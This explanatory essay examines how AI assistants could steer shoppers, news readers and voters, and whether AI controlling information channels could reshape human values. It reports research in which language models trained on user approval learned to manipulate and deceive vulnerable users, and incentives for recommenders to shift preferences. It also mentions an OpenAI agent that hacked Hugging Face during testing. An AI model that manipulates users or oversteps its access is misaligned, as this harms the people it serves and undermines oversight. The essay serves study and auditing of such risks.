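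Kalla's one-point estimate is for views on a policy, however, and votes for a candidate may be harder to change. A campaign also couldn't produce this shift by sending texts; it would need the companies that run the chatbots to cooperate, or a way to change the chatbots' answers without the companies' knowledge.

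## AI assistants as a source of news and shopping advice

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in the autumn of 2026, up from 100 million in November 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). These users bring their own questions to ChatGPT, whereas few voters answer a campaign's text messages. OpenAI can influence users without arguing for anything, because it decides how ChatGPT selects what to include in an answer.

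### How an assistant selects

Suppose Maria asks an assistant which walking boots to buy. It may answer from what its model learned in training, or it may search the web and read a few of the pages it finds. The developer can alter every step through training, the choice of search engine or written instructions like those that changed Grok's answers. Others can alter some of the steps too:

| Step | Example | Who else can alter it |
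|---|---|---|
| Retrieve sources | The assistant reads three reviews out of thousands | Publishers can block it or write pages to suit it, and governments can block websites |
| Cite sources | It links to one of the three | Publishers can make their pages easier to quote |
| Leave things out | It omits a complaint that one pair leaks | Governments can forbid some subjects |
| Order the options | It lists the most expensive pair first | Advertisers can pay for a better position, if the developer sells it |
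| Suggest what to do next | It offers to find a shop | Advertisers can pay to be that shop, if the developer allows it |

Omissions are the hardest to notice, because Maria would have to read the other reviews to learn about the leak. Some omissions are also unavoidable when several sources are condensed into a short summary. The median AI summary above Google search results in March 2025 was 67 words long, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit made up 15% of the cited sources, and news sites made up 5%.

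### Use for news

People still use chatbots for news much less than for other purposes. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) draws on an international survey in which 10% of people used them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main news source. Press Gazette reports that this use isn't rising in the United Kingdom or the United States.

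Among people who get news from chatbots, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. An assistant can therefore affect which news organisations people trust as well as which stories they read.

Publishers worry that people who get news from chatbots won't visit their sites. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19% from a search engine. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so nearly half of those users say they click through regularly. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or exaggerate how often they do so.

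### Fewer clicks from Google

Browsing records avoid that problem. Pew tracked 900 American adults for a month and collected 68,879 of their Google searches. It then repeated each search to see whether Google showed an AI Overview, an AI-generated summary at the top of the results. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits without a summary and 8% of visits with one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of those visits.

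The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches with one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how tall a mountain is may not need to visit one.

Thubron notes in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* that Google has long maintained that AI Overviews don't take clicks from websites. According to *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (askstudies, 2025), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2025 that AI Overviews were increasing the kinds of searches that show them by over 10%.

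A 10% increase in searches would not make up for the loss of clicks that Pew's figures suggest. At Pew's rates, 100 searches without summaries would produce 15 clicks, while 110 searches with summaries would produce about 10, including clicks on cited sources. Websites would still lose about a third of their visits from these searches.

A newer estimate is larger. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, calculated from December 2025 data that an AI Overview cut clicks on the top-ranked page by 58%, compared with 34.5% in its earlier study. The newer study wasn't an experiment either, and Ahrefs benefits from attention to the problem because its customers worry about losing traffic.

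### Advertisements in ChatGPT

Assistants are expensive to run, and most people use them without paying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. The company published its rules for advertising in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* in January 2026, and on 9 February it began showing advertisements to American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It has since introduced them in many other countries.

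OpenAI's main rule for advertisements in ChatGPT is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The advertisements carry a label and appear separately from the answer. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches them to the subject of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but not the conversations. During the test, OpenAI kept advertisements out of conversations about health and politics.

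The separation may become harder to maintain. OpenAI has suggested that users could soon ask an advertisement questions before buying. In November 2026 it introduced tools that let companies use AI agents to talk to potential customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A user could then move from an independent adviser to a seller's representative within the same app.

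OpenAI's advertising revenue has grown quickly. It had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The last figure probably overstates what OpenAI will earn over a year, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days for online shopping.

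Even $3 billion in advertising revenue would be only about $2.50 for each weekly ChatGPT user, whereas Meta earned about $55 for each daily user in 2025. Some advertising agencies complained in August that the advertisements weren't performing well, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). But OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it has a strong reason to sell more advertisements.

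### What other developers do

Google sells advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational version of search. In the United States, they can appear several times in one conversation. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) reports that American advertisers can't opt out. Google is also testing advertisements for prescription drugs in its AI answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*.

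In March 2026, Google showed no advertisements to people who had connected apps such as Gmail to AI Mode, but it has since dropped that limit and begun testing them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* quotes Google's new explanation that advertisements won't be based directly on a user's inbox. Summaries and inferences that AI Mode draws from the inbox may still help determine which advertisements the user sees.

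Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, refuses advertising and paid for a Super Bowl campaign that mocked OpenAI for accepting it. Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* quotes marketing experts who doubt that Anthropic will keep refusing ads now that it has shareholders to satisfy. Anthropic's pledge also allows features that help people find and buy products, and sellers might pay to have Claude recommend theirs.

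### Who is paid when an assistant sells something

An AI developer can earn money from a purchase without showing an advertisement. OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in September 2025 and charged merchants a fee for each completed sale. The company said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when ranking shops that sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether they offered Instant Checkout, which gave paying merchants an advantage.

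OpenAI's agents can now also make payments through ChatGPT Wallet, which the company built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet is available only to American subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans, who must confirm every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Those plans have no advertisements, but a commission on sales would still give a developer a financial interest in what its subscribers buy.

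Shoppers seem more willing to take an assistant's advice than to let it pay, so for now developers have more influence through recommendations than through checkout. In a survey by the marketing software company Klaviyo, only 6% of respondents were comfortable with an agent completing a purchase, according to Business News This Week's *AI Agents Boost Holiday Shopping Revenue* (2026). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Ads Hit $1 Billion Faster Than Google Ever Did* reports that ChatGPT's share of consumers' product research rose from 2% to 30% in two years.

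### A chatbot that recommends sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far a chatbot could steer shoppers if its developer allowed it. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 Americans who read e-books chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. They assigned each person to a search engine or to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models:

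| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

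The last column gives the average share of sponsored books among the books each person thought the system had favoured. People who noticed no bias count as zero.

Placing sponsored books first made little difference to how often people chose them, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Telling the chatbot to promote them made a large difference, with a persuasion rate of 47% relative to the neutral chatbot. When the chatbot concealed what it was doing, the rate fell to 19%, but fewer people noticed the promotion. Labels and a warning didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

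The chatbots rarely lied, but they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and they often added caveats about the other books. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used these techniques more. The researchers didn't vary the techniques separately, so they can't be sure which ones worked.

Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had steered toward a book kept it about as often as the others kept theirs. Salvi and his colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, but participants may not have minded much which of several suitable books they got. A book also costs little, and a shopper might resist more if the chatbot recommended the wrong boots or a bad loan.

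OpenAI's rule forbids the kind of promotion that worked in this experiment. The results therefore suggest how much a developer could gain by breaking such a rule and how few customers might notice.

### Writing assistants

Some assistants suggest how to finish a sentence, so they help choose users' words. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. These people expressed that side's view more often in their writing, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved towards it.

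Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later tested this effect on other political and social issues in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them didn't notice that its suggestions were biased. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the change in people's opinions. People may have persuaded themselves by writing the argument as if it were their own. Both studies measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they don't show whether the change lasts.

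### The older debate about search rankings

Researchers had raised similar concerns about search engines. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters for *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015). Participants used a mock search engine to learn about candidates, and the researchers varied which candidate the top results favoured. Epstein and Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more.

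That figure is the growth in a candidate's support, so a candidate favoured by 50 out of 100 undecided voters before the search would have 60 after it. Many participants were Americans judging Australian politicians they knew little about, so the pages they opened supplied most of their information. This may explain why ranking mattered so much more to them than to book shoppers, who could judge by their own tastes.

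Epstein and Robertson also tested warnings, this time with David Lazer and Christo Wilson. Alerting people to the biased ranking reduced the shift from 39% to 22%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 14%. People who saw the alerts opened more of the lower-ranked pages. Someone shopping through a chatbot has no such list, which may be one reason labels helped less in the bookshop.

Amit Singhal, then head of Google Search, replied in 2015 that Google had never re-ranked results to manipulate opinion. The experiments show what a biased ranking could do, but they don't show that Google has used one. A 2023 study of people's real Google searches, by Robertson and other colleagues, found that people chose to read more partisan news than Google showed them.

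### Text written for assistants

Companies and governments that don't own an assistant can publish material for it to find, as consultants proposed to do for a candidate for governor of Massachusetts. In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024), Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues tested ways to rewrite web pages for this purpose. Across 10,000 questions, methods such as adding quotations and statistics made a page up to 40% more visible in AI answers. If competing sites all did the same, much of the advantage would disappear.

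Estimates of how often chatbots repeat propaganda differ widely. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network that had published millions of articles. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites.

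NewsGuard's questions included leading ones, which could explain part of the gap. Alyukov and his colleagues found that chatbots mostly cited Pravda on subjects that reliable sites had hardly covered. If they are right, propagandists gain most from writing about obscure subjects, and reputable publishers can reduce the propaganda's influence by covering the same subjects. State media in a model's training data can affect its answers even when it doesn't search the web, so better sources online wouldn't remove that influence.

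### How outsiders could detect steering

One recommendation for an advertiser's boots is weak evidence of bias, because a chatbot may recommend different boots each time a shopper asks. A researcher can ask the same question many times before and after a company starts advertising with the chatbot's developer, and count how often the chatbot recommends that company's boots and those of similar companies that don't advertise. If only the advertiser's boots appear more often afterwards, the developer may be favouring its advertisers.

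The formula for the size of an advertising experiment also applies here. A researcher needs about 1,100 answers from each period to detect a rise from 20% to 25% in how often the assistant recommends a pair of boots, which is feasible for an outsider. OpenAI has also introduced advertisements in different countries at different times, which provides a natural experiment much like the spread of Globo's signal in Brazil.

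The wording of a chatbot's answers can also be a sign of hidden promotion. In the bookshop, the neutral chatbot described sponsored and other books in much the same way, but the one told to hide its promotion still wrote 29 more words about the sponsored ones. An auditor can measure such a difference across hundreds of conversations, even if no customer would notice it.

To use these methods, outsiders need to know who is paying. Developers could publish an archive of advertisers, commissions and dates, and let users save a record of the pages an assistant retrieved for each answer. Salvi and colleagues also suggest independent audits of the assistant's instructions. These would have detected the bias in the bookshop's chatbots, but would miss bias from training. Researchers would still have to test the answers, preferably through ordinary users' accounts so that the developer couldn't recognise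 the tests.

Researchers would also have to rule out influence from sellers. If an assistant keeps recommending the same boots, the manufacturer may have written web pages tailored to the assistant. Researchers could give the pages it retrieved to several other models and ask for a recommendation. If those models chose the same boots, the pages would be the likelier cause. Otherwise, the developer would need to explain the recommendation.

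## Whether an AI that controls information channels could reshape human values

An assistant that selects Maria's news and recommends her boots might also, over many years, change what she thinks matters in life. Nobody has tested this directly. The AI experiments so far measured purchases, signatures, donations or attitudes, mostly over minutes or weeks. The case for a change in values is therefore a chain of claims, and it fails if any one of them is false:

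- The system reaches most people.
- It goes on reaching them for years.
- They hear little from rival sources.
- It moves their values, and not only their attitudes to particular things.
- It moves those values in a consistent direction.

If the five claims were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. They probably aren't independent, since a system that reaches nearly everyone for years also leaves less room for rivals. But the calculation shows why someone can find each claim plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

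No single chatbot meets the first condition yet. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people worldwide. Evidence from older media gives some support to the fourth condition. Births fell in Brazil as the television network Globo's signal spread, though researchers can't be sure that a change in values caused the fall.

### Who would be doing the changing

People could use the system to change what others value. A government that wanted citizens to value obedience more, or an owner who wanted them to value equality less, could have a chatbot favour that view in millions of conversations. Governments already write schoolbooks for the same purpose.

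Training could also leave an AI system pursuing an outcome nobody chose. If human supervision got in the way, the system would benefit from a public that cared less about supervising AI. There is some evidence that AI systems overstep their limits. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. But that agent broke rules while pursuing a goal people had assigned to it, and the incident is not evidence that any system has tried to change what people value.

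An AI could also reshape people's values without anyone intending it. If a company trains a system to keep people engaged or win their approval, and people with certain values are easier to engage or please, training may favour behaviour that produces more such people, even if nobody at the company knows it.

### A model with two rates

A simple model shows why controlling the channels can matter more than having the best arguments. The numbers are invented. Suppose that each month a fraction a of the people without some value adopt it, and a fraction b of those who hold it drop it. If s is the share who hold the value now, then:

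next month's share = s + a × (1 − s) − b × s

The share stops changing when as many people adopt the value as drop it, which happens at:

final share = a/(a + b)

If each month 2% of the people without a value adopt it and 2% of those with it drop it, half the population ends up with the value. If a system that selects everyone's news raises the adoption rate to 3% and cuts the dropping rate to 1%, the share eventually rises to 75%. The gap between the current share and 75% shrinks by 4% a month (the sum of the two rates), so it halves in about 17 months.

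The table compares this with a brilliant one-off campaign that converts a tenth of the population overnight and then stops:

| Time | One-off campaign | Lasting change in both rates |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 50% |
| 1 year | 56% | 60% |
| 5 years | 51% | 73% |
| Eventually | 50% | 75% |

The campaign has a much larger effect in its first month, but that effect fades because people keep adopting and dropping the value at the same rates as before.

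Rivals also make a large difference. Suppose the system has 60% of people's attention and an equally persuasive rival with the other 40% pushes the opposite way. Their efforts mostly cancel out, and the final share is 55%. To reach 75% by argument alone, the system would have to be 2.3 times as persuasive as its rival. It could also reach 75% with its existing arguments if it took over the rival's audience.

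The monthly changes would be hard to detect. A researcher would need about 3,800 people who did not yet hold the value in each group to distinguish a 3% monthly adoption rate from 2%, according to the formula for sizing advertising experiments.

The model leaves out people's influence on one another, which may make a value spread faster once it is common, or provoke a backlash. It also leaves out that some people never change, that many hold a value only to some degree, and that older people die while children grow up with different sources of information. The rates may also be much too high for values. At 2% a month, someone keeps a value for about four years on average, which is short for something like a belief in freedom. If all the rates were a tenth as large, the final share would still be 75%, but the population would take 14 years to get halfway there, which would give critics, rivals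 and governments more time to respond.

### How training could shift preferences by accident

Developers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences stayed fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what can go wrong when preferences change and the system can influence them. In simplified form, a system that learns from users' reactions tries to maximise:

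total reward = R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + R(θ₃, a₃) + …

- a is what the system does at each step, such as showing a video.
- θ is the user's state of mind at that step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- R is how the user rates the action in that state of mind.

The system's actions affect the preferences it is trained to satisfy. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy videos to a man called Bob, who doesn't want them. The first video scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. Ten videos therefore score 800 in total, compared with zero if leaving Bob alone scores nothing. The system has done what its training rewards, and Bob is now satisfied, although he would have been horrified to hear the plan in advance.

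Judging every action by the user's original preferences instead would remove the system's reason to convert Bob. But if Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have a reason to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

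"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can change people's preferences. Each definition either rewarded some influence that people wouldn't want or was so cautious that in many situations the best action was to do nothing. Making the system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to change people but can introduce others.

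This mathematics shows that an incentive exists, but not that a real system would find the strategy or that people are as easy to convert as Bob. X's published formula, for instance, scores each post by the viewer's immediate reactions and has no term for what she will want next year. A company can still bring back the longer-term incentive by testing several versions of a feed for months and keeping the one people use most.

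Developers could try to measure the problem before releasing a system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method that learns from data how users' preferences change and predicts how a new recommender would change them. It then penalises the recommender for moving preferences too far from a baseline judged safe, such as users' initial preferences or those they would have after seeing random recommendations. In tests with simulated users, penalised recommenders kept preferences significantly closer to the baselines. Nobody can directly observe real people's preferences to check the predictions. Someone also has to decide which changes count as safe, which is both a moral and a technical question.

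Chatbots can learn manipulation in a similar way. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

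Ordinary checks could miss this. An auditor who read conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of picking no vulnerable users. The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people would respond the same way. But the selection resembles what Reuters reported about Meta's advertising system, in which people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them.

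### If machines make the culture

These studies concern one system and its users. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers whole societies. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture because AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most of the work involved, even if no AI system seizes power.

In their account of culture, songs, recipes, religions and ideologies compete to spread, and until now all of them have needed people to carry them. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. The harm was limited because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their community. If AI systems can produce, select, spread and consume culture, an idea could thrive even if it harmed people so much that it would have died out in the past.

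Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push culture in this direction. Many people don't get enough patience and affection from others, and AI can offer both. People take time to learn the dangers of a new technology, as they did with spam and social media. As more conversation and entertainment pass through AI, anyone who refuses to use it misses more. AI could also try out new ideas much faster than people can develop resistance to the harmful ones.

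In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney, which became an early example of an idea that machines help to preserve. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and this text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of instruction can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1. Sydney did little harm, and people spread most of the stories about it, so the example shows that models can pick up and repeat an earlier model's behaviour in this way, but not that the effect is powerful.

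In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. In the extreme outcome, networks of AI systems shape nearly everything people know about the world, for purposes unrelated to human welfare.

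The argument is about more than the quality of culture, because culture, money and government are linked. A company that profits from replacing workers can use some of the profit to persuade voters and officials to allow it, and then earn more. A state that gets its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Problems in any one of these areas could weaken people's ability to correct problems in the others.

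Kulveit and colleagues describe what might happen but don't measure how far it has gone. Their argument also depends on AI continuing to improve and spread. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The old safeguard may also have been weaker than the argument implies. Cigarettes killed customers for most of a century without destroying the societies where people smoked. Research, lawsuits and taxes reduced smoking, and people could still use these against a harmful AI as long as they kept control of universities, courts and parliaments. The danger is therefore greatest if AI takes over those institutions as well as entertainment.

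### Beliefs that feed on themselves

An AI system could also keep a society from changing its views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as a whole population becoming confident in false beliefs through feedback loops. In its mathematical model, lock-in requires both that people and AI learn from each other and that people trust the AI too much.

An invented example shows how the two combine. Maria thinks there is a 60% chance that a new diet is healthy, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Her chatbot was trained on text by people like her, so it also gives a 60% chance. If she treats its answer as independent evidence, she multiplies the two odds, gets 2.25 to 1, and is now 69% sure. She and others post their new opinion, the next chatbot is trained on those posts, and she consults it too. She is then 84% sure, and 96% sure after another round, even though nobody has learned anything about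 the diet.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also describes simulations in which such loops reduced the variety of knowledge and values. Variety fell before the population became locked in, so a decline might serve as an early warning. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the range of concepts narrowed when new versions of the models appeared. The paper treats this as only partial support. A new version may attract different users or different tasks, and people can discuss fewer concepts without changing their values.

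Unlike the shift in the two-rate model, lock-in doesn't require anything to push values in a particular direction. A chatbot that faithfully repeated the moral opinions of 2026 to children for fifty years could prevent them from changing those opinions as they otherwise would have.

### Whether the effects are too small

Most measured effects of AI persuasion are small outside the laboratory, and they fade. The covert chatbot barely changed its users' views over eight weeks. Only about 15% of the effect of a single open conversation remained after five to ten months.

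Repeated persuasion would not necessarily overcome this fading. If the fading took seven months at a steady rate, the effect shrank by about 24% each month. An assistant that added one point every month would then never build up more than about 4 points. The argument that AI could reshape human values depends on changes that last longer.

Some changes in values can last for decades. Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still more likely than other Germans to hold extreme anti-Semitic views fifty years later. A person may also build friendships, a career or a family around a value, which makes it harder to drop than an opinion about pensions. But the Nazi state controlled children's schools and youth groups and punished dissent. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that a chatbot could have the same effect on adults who use it for recipes and emails. That evidence is much less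 reassuring about an AI tutor that children use every day from the age of five, because no one has studied such use for long enough.

### Choice and competition

People can also choose other sources. Those who dislike a chatbot's opinions can close it, just as viewers switch off preachy dramas. This protects them only if they notice the influence and are curious enough to look elsewhere. Most book shoppers didn't notice that a chatbot was promoting sponsored titles, and few students in Beijing used free software to read foreign news.

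Competition between AI companies limits their influence on people's values if their systems favour different ones. A chatbot that favours tradition and one that favours change may largely cancel out, as rival advertisements do. But competition won't cancel a bias that all the systems share. If every company trains its chatbot to win approval, and flattery wins approval, switching chatbots won't help someone escape flattery. Tobacco companies likewise competed for smokers while together encouraging doubt that smoking causes cancer. A company whose chatbot didn't flatter might even lose users to rivals whose chatbots did, which is the kind of pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Whether competition protects values therefore depends on how much the systems differ in training and purpose rather than on how many there are.

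### When change is an improvement

A further objection is that changing people's values might be good. After cable television arrived in rural Indian villages, women said there were fewer situations in which a man was justified in beating his wife, and few people would want to reverse that change. An AI that had protected people's values as they were in 1800 would have protected slavery. Kulveit and colleagues themselves point out that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

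This is a good reason not to aim for an AI that leaves values untouched, but it doesn't follow that a system should push people towards better ones. Whoever controls the system might be wrong about what is better, and people who had absorbed the new value from every source they use would struggle to discover the mistake. Past reformers had to win over opponents who could argue back, and their bad ideas often lost.

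### Telling legitimate change from imposed change

Suppose Maria comes to believe that animal suffering matters a great deal. In one case, she has visited a farm, read arguments on both sides and talked with friends who disagree. In another, her AI assistant has left out most of what farmers say in response for three years, because stories about suffering animals kept her reading. She defends the same value just as sincerely in both cases, so neither the value nor her sincerity shows how she came to hold it.

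The approval of a person's earlier self is a poor test of whether a change in her values is acceptable, because it would often rule out growing up. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but once he was living as a poet he would hate it. His earlier self approves of the change and his later self doesn't. In the case of Bob the conspiracy theorist, the earlier self disapproves and the later self approves. The later self's approval is no better as a general test, because people who have been successfully manipulated are glad of the change.

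Carroll and colleagues also found that changing the story around an example can make the same influence look good or bad, even though the mathematics stays the same. The test therefore has to consider how the change came about:

- Did Maria know that someone was trying to influence her, and why?
- Could she easily have found the case against?
- Did the influence work through reasons or experiences that she could examine?
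- Could she still change her mind later?

These questions matter in practice. In one experiment, telling people a chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its effect, which suggests that some of its influence depended on their not knowing. The questions also do not rule out influence such as the farm visit, the anti-smoking campaign or a friend's honest argument.

OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, including human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

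Carroll and colleagues raise a case in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for junk food. The Model Spec also covers a similar case. Under OpenAI's rule, if the user later orders a cake, the assistant should check with her first but place the order if she explicitly cancels her earlier instruction. Zvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Following Alice's current wishes limits the assistant's power over her, but it doesn't protect her if the assistant has helped to change her mind.

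Tests for one person also miss influence on a whole population. If a billion people each got an honest answer to a moral question from one company's AI, and hardly any of them used their freedom to look further, the company's choice of what to include would still shape all their opinions. Checking for imposed change therefore also means checking whether a society keeps a variety of views and independent places to find them.

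### How developers class the risk

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as one of four main risks from its models, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and the models' ability to act autonomously. The four categories appeared in the first, beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, according to a copy of the text.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework. The company said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reports that some critics singled out this removal. Under the new framework, a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow change in values is not instantaneous, but it could be irremediable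 if people no longer wanted to undo it. It is harder to show that the risk is measurable, because companies can test whether a ten-minute chatbot conversation changes someone's view on a pension rule, but they have no comparable test for changes in values over a decade.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI committed not to allow its models to be used for large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Zvi reports that the 2026 update left such principles unchanged. OpenAI said in 2026 that its current models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework again, but concerns about hacking prompted the rewrite.

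Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction in September 2025 by adding harmful manipulation to the capabilities it watches for. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to add to harm on a severe scale. Google must then show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model publicly.

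Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, because it expects the harm to develop more slowly than in its other scenarios and thinks society can defend itself. That is reasonable for an election campaign, whose claims opponents and journalists can answer, but less reassuring for changes in values, because slow change is also harder to notice.

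The threshold also belongs to the framework's section on misuse, so it was designed for cases where people use a model to manipulate others. Google covers systems that might escape human control in another section. A chatbot that shifted values because its training rewarded approval would fit neither section well. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments much like those on political persuasion, which compare people who use an AI told to steer them, an AI not told to, or no AI. These experiments can detect a model that manipulates people, even without instructions, but not a shift in values that takes years.

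### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright. According to the Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the ban covers techniques that people can't perceive, such as very brief images, and others that impair their free choice without their being aware of it or able to resist. The ban applies only if the AI also distorts behaviour in a significantly harmful way. The explanatory text includes harms that accumulate over time, which could help in a case about gradual influence. But a court would need to identify the harm, and it is hard to prove that someone has been harmed by coming to care about different things.

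For the most advanced models, the act also requires developers to assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The experts who led the drafting assumed these duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for such models since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

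The word "strategic" suggests a plan, so a company might argue that an unintended shift in values falls outside the definition. Regulators could partly answer this by pointing out that signatories to the code must also look for risks beyond the four and consider whether a model tends to manipulate people or conflicts with human values. Signatories must also keep monitoring models after release. As part of that monitoring, a company could survey a random sample of its users about their values every year and compare their answers with those of people randomly assigned to a differently trained version of the same chatbot.
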